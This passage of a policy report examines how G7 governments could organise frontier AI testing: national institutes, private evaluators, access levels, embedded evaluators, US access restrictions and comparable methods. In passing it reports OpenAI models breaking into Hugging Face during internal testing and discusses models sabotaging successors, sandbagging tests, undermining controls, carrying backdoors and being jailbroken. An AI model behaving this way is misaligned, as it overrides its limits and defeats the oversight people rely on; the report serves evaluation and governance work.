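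Italy has divided its duties under the AI Act between two agencies. The Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) approves and monitors the organisations that check whether AI systems meet European requirements. The National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) supervises the market and, according to Key4biz's *AI Act, ecco i poteri e i compiti di AgID e ACN*, can demand documents, carry out technical checks and act against systems that break the rules. UK AISI lacks these inspection powers. But they exist to enforce product rules in Italy and do not change the European AI Office's responsibilities, so they cannot replace a team that tests frontier models.

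ACN has sought access to such models mainly to use them. Its deputy director, Nunzia Ciardi, told the Italian parliament that the agency wanted to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Cybersecitalia's *AI Cyber, Ciardi (ACN): Dialoghi con Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that ACN's talks with Anthropic stopped when the United States restricted foreigners' access to certain systems and resumed once the restriction ended. Dividing the work between AgID and ACN may also slow Italy down. L'Identità's *La sfida dell'Ai al tempo dell'AgID e dell'Acn*, a commentary, argues that AgID's concern for an open market conflicts with ACN's concern for national security, and neither agency can overrule the other. A G7 partner that needed a quick Italian answer about a dangerous model might struggle to find out who could give it.

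### Specialists outside government

Most private evaluators concentrate on one kind of danger or one method. METR, in Berkeley, tests autonomy, including whether a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. It has also begun to review developers' own reasoning. It examined the method and evidence in Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might commit sabotage. In other work, METR read an unredacted safety document, and so could say publicly whether the developer's redactions were reasonable.

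Apollo Research, in London, tests models for deception and scheming. Irregular specialises in cyber capabilities and SecureBio in biological risks. Transluce emphasises white-box evaluation, which examines a model's internal workings as well as its answers. FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs try to defeat safeguards. Miles Brundage led the work on frontier AI auditing, and his organisation, AVERI, has so far contributed to the design of audits.

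Some areas of evaluation have few or no specialists. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outsider who had explicitly assessed a frontier company's safety culture, and no third-party test of a Chinese model before its release. A G7 scheme might do little about Chinese developers, but it could pay somebody to study how American or French companies make safety decisions.

Several of these organisations coordinate through the AI Evaluator Forum, established in December 2025. Its founders are Transluce, METR, RAND, AVERI, SecureBio, Princeton HAL, the Collective Intelligence Project and Meridian Labs. Apollo Research and Irregular were not among them. The forum's first standard, AEF-1, covers who carried out an evaluation, what it included, and what limits the developer placed on access and publication. The forum could give G7 officials a single place to discuss standards with private evaluators,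 but its members still test separately, so officials would have to arrange tests directly with members such as METR or SecureBio.

### A few hundred people

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that "only a few hundred" full-time employees worked specifically on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. They based the estimate on public information about four main organisations. METR had about 21 to 50 staff, Apollo Research about 15 to 20, and UK AISI more than 100 technical staff. They gave no number for CAISI.

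The published figures add up to roughly 140 to 170 people. The estimate of a few hundred also includes CAISI, UK AISI's other staff and all the smaller organisations, for which there is no published count. It is precise enough to show that the field has hundreds of specialists rather than thousands, but too rough for a government to plan a budget. The number has probably grown since, given the new money in Britain and the new institute in Germany.

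The estimate also can't show how the work is spread across countries, because all four organisations are American or British. It would have missed a large team in Paris or Tokyo. Most of the specialists probably work in the United States or Britain, but nobody has published a proper count. The AI Evaluator Forum is somewhat better evidence, since its eight founders are all in those two countries. CEPA also reports that only one institute outside the United States could assess Mythos.

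These people couldn't do everything governments might ask. Brundage and colleagues thought evaluators couldn't immediately give every frontier developer the most demanding kind of audit, though less demanding audits of most developers were probably feasible. They suggested training academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills. The shortage is worse in some fields, such as biosecurity, where few people can design a good test. A new G7 testing body would have to recruit from the same pool, and might well take its first staff from UK AISI and METR, so it would add little capacity until it had trained people of its own.

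### The Network and its bilateral neighbours

Most of the G7's public institutes already belong to the Network. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy are linked to it only through the EU. Germany could now apply with its own institute, but Italy would first have to decide which agency should represent it.

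The Network took its present name in December 2025, replacing "safety" with "measurement", "evaluation" and "science". The British and American institutes had also dropped "safety" from their names that year. The new name describes the Network's work fairly well. Its members compare methods and agree on good practice, and in 2026 they completed a first guide for third-party evaluators. They plan further guidance on AI agents.

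Because the Network is informal, it cannot require developers to provide models or members to test them. It also cannot settle disagreements between institutes about how dangerous a model is. The G7 could ask the Network for a common method, but national governments would need to promise that their institutes would use it. The Network's membership also complicates sensitive work. Its discussions would include officials from Kenya and Singapore but not Germany, and a government with an alarming finding about a biological weapon might prefer to tell a smaller group.

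Agreements between two countries can be more specific. Britain and Canada announced a partnership on the science of AI safety in May 2024 and renewed it on 13 October 2026. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) sets out their agreement to work on compatible security standards and to have their institutes regularly share what they know about frontier capabilities, new risks and test methods. They will also pass sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

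They promised only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, so they are not obliged to carry out either. Singapore and South Korea have gone further by completing joint tests, though only of whether AI agents leak data. The G7 could learn from them that two institutes can run a joint test without waiting for a treaty or a summit.

Britain, Canada and the United States can exchange secret findings through Five Eyes channels they have used for decades, but France, Germany, Italy and Japan are not members. If the G7 relied on existing ties to share sensitive results, those four countries would need separate arrangements or would not receive them.

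### Deciding who should write which test

A scheme with so few specialists has to choose carefully who does what. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, offers a method for deciding who should design a test. Who should run it is often a separate question, although whoever does may need to know a good deal about its design.

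A G7 system could have tests written in four ways. A public institute can write the test itself, which protects secrets and keeps the test independent of the AI companies but takes up scarce staff time. It can write the test with hired experts, or give grants to outside groups, which increases the supply of evaluators but makes quality harder to control. The AI company can also write the test, which is cheap and draws on the people who know the model best, but they have an interest in a favourable result.

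Thurnherr and colleagues announce nine criteria for choosing between these arrangements and describe eight:

- **Knowledge of the risk.** A test about viruses needs people who understand virology.
- **Secrecy.** Some tests require classified information and staff with security clearance.
- **Urgency.** If serious harm could come soon and no good test exists, the quickest capable team should write one.
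- **Incentives.** The worse the possible harm, the more it matters that the people writing the test want to prevent it. Governments should do more where companies and their contractors have other interests.
- **Access to the model.** Some tests work on any model, while others depend on repeated experiments with one.
- **Cost.** Experts, data and computing time can all be expensive.
- **Technical skill.** Eliciting a model's full capability is a skill in itself.
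- **Verifiability.** A government can rely on an outsider's test more safely if it can check that the test works.

Decision-makers first rule out evaluators that lack the necessary expertise, clearance, access or money. They then ask which of the rest would work fastest and most efficiently, and which are independent enough given the danger. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, they should also ask whether, and how soon, a public body would notice a faulty test.

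The easiest case is a classified weapons test. Suppose a government wants to know whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, and wants testers to use deep access to get around every safeguard. Thurnherr and colleagues consider a similar example and conclude that public institutes should write the test in-house. Private organisations have difficulty using classified material on a large scale, and the law bars them from the most sensitive material. Within the G7, the job would probably go to Britain or the United States, whose institutes have the relevant experience and national security agencies to support them.

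Governments should avoid classifying more of this work than necessary. Much biological testing uses no secrets. For example, an evaluator can learn a lot by checking whether a model helps a novice fix a failed laboratory procedure. Thurnherr and colleagues propose that governments fund several outside groups to run such studies. SecureBio could do some of this work, which would free the government's cleared experts for the tests only they can run.

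A cyber range is a mock network like the one UK AISI built for its 32-step attack. For simpler cyber tests that need no special access, Thurnherr and colleagues recommend public funding for several outside groups, and perhaps a requirement for AI companies to write their own tests, because many people outside government understand cybersecurity and most of the information is unclassified. The same reasoning applies to ranges, which they don't discuss. A range's builders need no access to the model that will later attack it, and a government can check their work by asking human experts to attempt the same attack.

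The main objection is cost, because someone has to build the range, keep it up to date and pay for the computing time each attempt uses. The G7 would do better to fund a few good ranges and share them than to have seven institutes each build a poor one. Irregular could build a range modelled on a company network, and BSI could advise on it. If the range copied the real defences of a power station or a bank, a government agency should build it, because the plans would help an attacker.

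The third case is a multilingual safeguard test. Evaluators would check whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Japanese, Italian or Quebec French. The memo does not include this example, but its criteria give a fairly clear answer. The test needs fluent speakers who know how local people would phrase the request and can tell whether the reply would really help them. It needs no classified information, and it needs little access because the evaluators use the public version. A second team can easily check the result by repeating the prompts.

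Each country should therefore write the part in its own language, either in its public institute or through a university or company that the institute pays. The countries would need a common design so that a refusal in German counted the same as one in English. The OECD website's roadmap article recommends a similar balance between standard tests and local adaptation. Testing in their own languages is the most promising area for members without much testing capacity, such as Italy and Japan, because neither UK AISI nor CAISI could easily do it as well.

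### What specialisation would gain, and the dependence it would create

Dividing subjects among countries would save scarce staff from writing the same test several times. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes in countries with frontier companies may be best placed to write tests that need deep access, and might write and run critical tests for the others. Inspect, free evaluation software published by UK AISI, already makes this easier, and several national institutes and private evaluators use it, including in the United States. If the German institute wrote a test in Inspect, its British or American counterpart could run it on a model that German staff were not allowed to access.

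CAISI would do most of the deep-access work in a G7 system, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are American. INESIA would be the natural choice for Mistral AI, which is French. CAISI would need far more money to test for seven countries, and the other six countries would depend on what the American government allowed CAISI to tell them.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting UK AISI test it, though American bodies had access. Three weeks later Anthropic and OpenAI launched further models, and Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold them from British testers until American agencies had finished their reviews. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, an American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model because the companies were American. UK AISI had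 nevertheless tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the policy evidently allowed British testing once the American reviews were done.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. By then British ministers could announce that UK AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though they never confirmed that it had lost access more widely. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology could not assume any arrangement was permanent. In 17 days, a company can release a model and sell it to millions of people. CEPA quotes Bradley as calling the British partnership with Washington "very robust". If even Britain can lose access, Italy and Japan should not count on keeping it.

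Relying on Britain would also carry risks. If UK AISI were the only institute testing for biological weapons, no other team could repeat its work to catch mistakes, and a future British government could cut its budget. Thurnherr and colleagues warn against letting a public institute become a "single point of failure". The G7 could reduce this risk by having at least two institutes able to test for each of the most serious dangers, even if one usually took the lead. That would cost more and use more of the few hundred specialists, so it makes sense only for dangers such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks.

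Smaller institutes can also practise on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough computing power can download and test them without permission. UK AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A team in Berlin or Rome could use such models to train its staff and try out its methods, but it would learn nothing about an American model due for release the following week.

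## How evaluators get access to a model, and when

To test a closed model, an evaluator needs the developer's permission. The two sides have to agree on which models the permission covers, when testing starts, how long it lasts, what the evaluator may see and which of its staff may see it. Governments can also intervene. In June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from accessing two new models.

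### Which models, and how early

The simplest rule would require a test of every frontier model before release. A release is public, so people would notice if a company skipped the test. But the rule would miss companies' internal use of models, which often begins long before release. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an internal test.

METR used a different rule in early 2026, when it studied the risks from AI agents that companies use in-house. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models at the time, including the raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). This rule would suit a G7 scheme better because a company couldn't avoid a test by delaying a release. But only the developer knows which of its models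 is the most capable, so evaluators would have to take the developer's word.

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. During internal use, a model that worked against its developer could also sabotage its successor. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was trying to become an evaluator inside AI companies. But the point about timing is hard to dispute, since a test in the week before release cannot prevent something the model did months earlier.

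Late tests are still necessary because training changes a model and only the final version reaches the public. An evaluator who tested only an early version might miss an ability the model acquired later.

### How long evaluators get

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (the Code), at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators often got much less time. In 2025, outside evaluators had about a week with each of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

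In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have and try familiar ways of prompting the model. They seldom have time to write a new test, adapt an old one or repeat a run that failed for technical reasons. The week is useful if they find a dangerous ability, but if they find none, they can say only that the model has no obvious one.

Longer tests require more support from the developer's staff and may delay the release. The developer may also keep changing the model during the 20 days, in which case the results won't quite describe the version it sells. Repeating a few of the most important tests on the final version would help with this.

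If seven institutes in a G7 scheme took turns testing a model and each had 20 business days, testing would last 28 weeks, and no developer would hold back a model for that long. The institutes would have to test simultaneously or divide the work.

### What each level of access lets an evaluator conclude

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level sets how deeply evaluators can access the model, how much information they get about it, and how much time they have.

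At AL1, evaluators have black-box access, which means they can send the model prompts and read its replies but can't look inside it. The developer gives them more than an ordinary customer gets, including the model's chains of thought, checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training), and a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse harmful requests. Evaluators can also switch off the filters around the model, and the developer tells them which dangerous subjects the training data covered and what safeguards it uses. This access lets them find obvious weaknesses and roughly estimate what the model can do, but they can't rule out rare behaviour because they can't try every prompt.

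Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator with black-box access would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. After release, a million such attempts would produce it about 100 times.

AL2 adds what Charnock and colleagues call grey-box access. Evaluators can see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each token. They can combine these to calculate the chance of that exact dangerous answer without waiting for it to appear. They can also fine-tune the model, giving it a little extra training on data they choose to see whether that brings out a hidden ability. The developer describes its own test methods in detail and shows how its filters respond to each prompt. Evaluators at this level can make a much firmer estimate of the most a model can do, and can aim their attacks at the weak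 points of its safeguards.

AL3 is white-box access, which lets evaluators view and change the numbers inside the model as it works. They also receive full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data. They might find signs that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test, which its answers alone would not show. Charnock and colleagues expect AL3 to give the most accurate results, but the evidence comes from open models. In January 2026 they wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model.

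A developer can't fully make up for shallow access by handing over more documents. For example, backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) are very hard to find through prompts, even for someone who has read all the training data. Deeper access also takes longer to use, but evaluators who are short of time can partly compensate by using log-probabilities, which let them get reliable figures from fewer attempts.

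The main argument against deeper access is security. Someone with log-probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and design, and someone with white-box access might reconstruct some of its parameters. Charnock and colleagues think developers can reduce these risks by having evaluators work on site or through an interface that keeps the parameters on the developer's own servers. Developers could also use temporary accounts and log what each evaluator opened.

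### What the EU means by "appropriate" access

Companies that sign the Code must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code does not define the word. It offers three standards, and Charnock and colleagues match each to one of their access levels.

| Level | When it would suit | Time for testing | Matching standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
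| AL2 | A model with a significant jump in capability | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" processes |

This is the researchers' interpretation, and they admit others could read the Code differently. On their reading, signatories must provide at least AL1. A one-week test like those of the two Claude models would therefore fall below the lowest level, however much the evaluators were allowed to see.

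Charnock and colleagues believe that AL2 is already within reach. By the time they wrote, Anthropic and OpenAI had given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safeguards, along with details of how the safeguards worked and their known weaknesses. This gave the two public institutes fairly deep access to at least that part of the system.

OpenAI signed the Code in the summer of 2025, according to CIO Dive. The EU can enforce the law behind it, but the Code gives other countries' public institutes no obvious way to get access to models. An American developer could probably comply by hiring American evaluators, in which case the German and Italian governments would learn little.

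### The voluntary agreements and the American order

CAISI and UK AISI get access to models through voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company as one of the first to sign. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give both institutes models for pre-deployment testing, but it gives details of the work with UK AISI only for Microsoft.

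Microsoft and CAISI plan to look for unexpected behaviour and routes to misuse, and to develop shared datasets and procedures for such tests. UK AISI will work with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and on how chatbots treat users in sensitive situations. Microsoft also intends to cooperate with other countries' institutes through the Network, but it mentioned sharing only priorities and methods with them, not models.

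Developers have their own reasons to take part, and OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the two institutes with concrete improvements to its systems. But a company can give evaluators less time or more limited access for its next model.

The testing framework in President Trump's executive order of June 2026 is also voluntary. It applies to "covered frontier models" and its aims include cybersecurity, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. The order is meant to help the American government test models, so the other six G7 members would benefit only if Washington chose to share the results.

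### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI and spoke of "employee-like access". An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for weeks or months and can follow a model through training, which would meet Apollo's objection to late tests.

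Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Employees can talk to them as they would to a colleague. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* lists a few exceptions to this access, including customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic holds back the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. The team is also kept separate within METR, so colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's material.

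METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of access, with METR alone at the top. SecureBio, in the bottom tier, carries out limited reviews and needs permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information than SecureBio and can publish freely.

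OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** will place six people in the company for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. It set out the plan in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success.
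- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing the company's own tests for deception and similar faults.
- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models during training.

Goodfire's work may be an early case of outsiders using white-box methods on a closed model. But its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the work looked a lot like contract work.

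The terms at OpenAI are tighter than METR's at Anthropic. Transluce explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on any request for further access. The team will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but can't publish results about it. The complete findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable.

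In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees point out what evaluators are missing. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

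Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, praised the choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. He seems to be right, since Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Both programmes depend on the companies' goodwill. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see and which risks they investigate.

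It is too early to judge the results, because Transluce was not due to start until December. An earlier METR project at Anthropic gives some idea of what deep access can produce. METR interviewed staff and had internal data covering about 11 weeks. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes an Anthropic co-founder who said this work was separate from the embedded programme.

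METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could state its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. A G7 government that relied on embedded evaluators would be in a similar position unless its agreement with the developer let its own officials read the unredacted report. None of the evaluators the two companies have named is a public institute.

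### The American restriction on foreigners

A government can stop foreign evaluators from testing a model even if the developer cooperates fully. In June 2026 Trump ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models, citing national security. On Friday 12 June the company disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. Presumably it could not quickly tell which users were foreign. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* differs slightly, reporting that Anthropic shut out a broad range of foreign users.

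The order applied equally to allies and adversaries. It was still in force on 17 June, when the Évian summit ended. Italy's cybersecurity agency was later able to resume its talks with Anthropic, which shows that the order had been lifted, but the press reports do not make clear when. Britain's loss of access in September was a separate episode.

An order restricting foreign nationals' access to a model applies wherever they work. As worded, it would cut off a French researcher at METR's Berkeley office, while an American working in London might keep access. Apollo Research is a London organisation, and a similar order against OpenAI could remove much of the team Apollo plans to place at OpenAI. Having evaluators work on the developer's premises reduces the risk of leaks, but it doesn't protect them from losing access under such an order.

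The "trusted partners" idea was a response to the order. At the summit's opening dinner, representatives of several countries raised wider access with the Americans, mainly Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The partners could be countries or companies. Al Majalla describes the idea as a compromise in which the partners would accept conditions of use and oversight that satisfied the United States.

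This would have replaced a blanket ban with a list. A country on the list could at least have planned on access, but Washington would have decided which countries were on it and could presumably have removed them. The reports from Évian describe talks about such a scheme, not a decision to create one.

### Why using a model is different from testing it

Even a generous version of the scheme might have done little for evaluators, because its purpose, The Straits Times reported, was to let partners use American models to build stronger cyber defences. The president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, said at the lunch in Évian that it was in both sides' interest for the EU to use the best models. The EU had also asked for Mythos for a different purpose, to study the model's implications.

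Evaluators need access to a model before its release, with its safeguards switched off and enough capacity to repeat a test thousands of times. A water company that wants to scan its network for weaknesses instead needs ongoing access to the released model, working normally. If a public institute logged in as a customer, usage limits might leave it with too few results for reliable statistics, and other customers would already have access to any dangerous capability it found.

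Before Trump's order, Anthropic had let selected organisations in more than 15 countries use Mythos to scan their systems. Some of these organisations were in health care, power and water. But outside the United States, only UK AISI could test the model.

The United States might find testing easier to allow than use in some ways, because testing involves a few vetted people on equipment the developer controls. In other ways it is harder to allow, because a model without safeguards would be the most dangerous version to leak. If a G7 text promised only "access to frontier models", it would be unclear whether that meant testing or use, and governments eager to protect their banks and power stations would probably settle for being able to use the models.

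### Three ways to give a G7 system access

The G7 could ask each developer to sign a single agreement with all seven members' institutes. Every institute would get the same access level and notice period, and Italy would no longer have to negotiate from a weaker position than Britain. One set of terms would also save the developer's staff much time. But the developer would have to support up to seven teams at once and trust all of them with its secrets. It would probably offer AL1 to so large a group and reserve deeper access for the institutes it already knew. Some members would also gain rights they don't yet have the staff to use. Another order against foreigners would suspend the agreement for everyone except CAISI.

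A second possibility is for the institute in the developer's home country to test on behalf of the others. Of the three arrangements, this needs the least new access, because CAISI already has agreements with the American companies, and it is the only one that an American ban on foreigners would leave largely intact. However, the other members would depend on CAISI and might suspect it of being lenient with American companies.

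Testing at a distance is also difficult in practice, because elicitation involves a lot of trial and error. Suppose a German team sends a cyber test to Washington and the model fails at the fourth step because of a broken tool. Someone who can read the full record of the attempt will spot the fault and run the test again. If CAISI returned only the score, the German team would conclude that the model was weak. Testing on behalf of others therefore works best for standard automated tests, and it works only if the home institute sends back the full records.

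Under the third arrangement, a joint team from several institutes would work on the developer's premises, much as METR's team does at Anthropic. The model would stay on the company's servers, so the developer could offer AL2 or even AL3 access more safely. British, Japanese and French testers would see the same evidence at the same time and could correct a faulty test on the spot. A team of six at each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would take 18 people from a field of a few hundred, perhaps for months. Smaller institutes could spare one or two people at most.

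The developers would want to approve the team members, as OpenAI does with Transluce's staff. Governments would need to settle beforehand what the members could report home. Otherwise, after four months in San Francisco, they might not be allowed to tell their own ministers what they had seen. The United States would also have to exempt named team members from any future restriction on foreigners.

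A sensible division would have the home institute test minor updates and joint teams test only models that seem far more capable than their predecessors. The G7 could start on the updates immediately under CAISI's existing agreements. Joint teams would give the other members much better evidence about the most dangerous models, but the United States would have to consent, and in 2026 it did not consent even to a coordination group.

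## Making results comparable across countries

Suppose CAISI tests a new American model on behalf of the other G7 members and reports that it failed a hacking test. Officials in Berlin can rely on that result only if they know how CAISI ran the test, and they can compare it with a British result only if UK AISI ran the test in much the same way. Public institutes have made some progress. They have tested models together three times since 2024, and the Network published its first common guidance in July 2026. But the guidance leaves out most of the tests for the risks that worry governments, and the joint exercises show that even careful teams can easily get different results.

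### What has to match

Both institutes have to test the same model, and a product name doesn't guarantee that. A developer can change a model without renaming it, and companies that host the same model may run it differently. Some compress it to save money, and some limit how much text it can take in at once. *Best Practice* (2026), the guidance for third-party evaluators from the Network (NAAIMES), recommends that they record the model's version and the company hosting it, then check that their early results roughly match the developer's published scores. A large gap may mean that they are testing a degraded copy.

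Each institute also needs to know whether the others left the model's safeguards on. If CAISI switched them off and INESIA left them on, scores of 80% from CAISI and 10% from INESIA could both be right, because refusals would lower INESIA's score. Under the guidance, evaluators should state and justify their choice, and describe any attempts to get around the safeguards.

Elicitation is harder to standardise. The Network distinguishes between how evaluators produce a model's answers and how they mark them. Evaluators should always mark answers by the same criteria, but they may need different prompts for different models if they want to know the most each can do, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look weak. Two institutes could therefore both follow the guidance and still use different prompts on the same model. Anyone relying on their results would need to see the prompts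 they used and the ones they rejected.

The guidance suggests splitting the questions into three sets to keep tuning separate from scoring. Evaluators explore with two to five questions, tune their prompts on about 70–80% of the rest, and use the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. Institutes that share a test would also need to share the split. If British testers tuned a prompt on some questions and Japanese testers then used that prompt to score the model on the same questions, the Japanese score would probably be too high.

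The computing budget can matter as much as the prompt, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6 in UK AISI's simulated network attack. An institute with little money might want to run a cheaper version of a test, but the Network left open whether that is good practice.

A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so evaluators should ask each question several times. The temperature setting controls how random the answers are, but setting it to zero does not remove all the variation, because the way a provider groups requests can change the output.

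Evaluators then have to turn several attempts into one score. They can report the average success rate or use pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten, since 1 − 0.7¹⁰ is about 0.97. One institute could therefore report 30% and another 97% for the same model, and both would be correct. The average is more useful to a company that wants a dependable assistant, while pass@10 may be better for assessing the risk from an attacker who can keep trying until something works.

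The score also needs a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, has proposed more refined statistical models for estimating this uncertainty. NIST tried them on results from 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, and found that the statistical models were in many cases more precise than current techniques.

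### The guidance and the American draft behind it

The Network based its guidance on NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices that CAISI drafted. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The Network took its three principles for designing a test from this draft: results should be comparable, the test should resemble real use, and evaluators should control costs. The Network refers readers to the draft for details of almost every step. Its own additions are for third-party evaluators and include more specific advice on elicitation.

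NIST's draft has a section on analysing and reporting results, but this did not carry over to the Network's guidance, which leaves the interpretation of results out of scope. Two institutes could therefore follow the Network's guidance, get the same score for a model, and still disagree about how dangerous it is.

CAISI had considerable influence on the Network's preliminary consensus. After the members met in San Diego in December 2025, NIST (2026) wrote that the consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, and that CAISI would continue to advocate for American interests in the Network's discussions. Other G7 governments may not like that, but it could help them in 2027. The White House objected to France's high-level group as unnecessary bureaucracy, but it would have more difficulty objecting to testing practices that came largely from an American agency.

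A common G7 method would also have to work in Europe. The EU's code of practice requires evaluations to be reproducible and to show that their results reflect the model rather than a flaw in the test. The results must also hold outside the test. These requirements seem compatible with the Network's guidance, which recommends keeping full logs and recording every setting so that others can repeat the work.

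The bigger problem is the guidance's limited scope. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) covers existing automated tests, mostly question-and-answer tests of capability. It explicitly leaves out other methods, including red-teaming, tests of AI agents, uplift studies and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

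UK AISI's 32-step attack tests an AI agent, so the guidance does not cover it. The guidance also does not cover testing whether a model breaks into systems unprompted, or trying to persuade a public model to ignore its safeguards. The Network says that many of its practices also apply to agents, but so far governments have a common method only for the cheapest tests, not for those from which they would learn the most about hacking.

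The institutes have not agreed on a standard report either. In San Diego they agreed that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat a test, and should describe each evaluation separately. But UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports no consensus on how flexible a report template should be. The G7 could settle part of this without waiting for further research, by requiring a short form that lists the model version, safeguards, prompts, token budget, number of attempts, scoring rule and uncertainty. Evaluators could add whatever else a particular test required.

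### Three joint tests

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint test, a pilot in November 2024, shortly before the Network's inaugural meeting. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* calls the pilot a "proof-of-concept". The institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on school mathematics, reading comprehension and multilingual exam questions. Korea AISI concluded from the pilot that testing in several languages was possible and that the institutes needed to align their methods.

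The second exercise, which the Network first presented in Paris in February 2025, examined whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), covers two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes started with 699 English prompts about violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, and produced more than 6,000 translations of them. Singapore ran the tests. An AI model marked the replies, and people in the participating institutes checked its marking.

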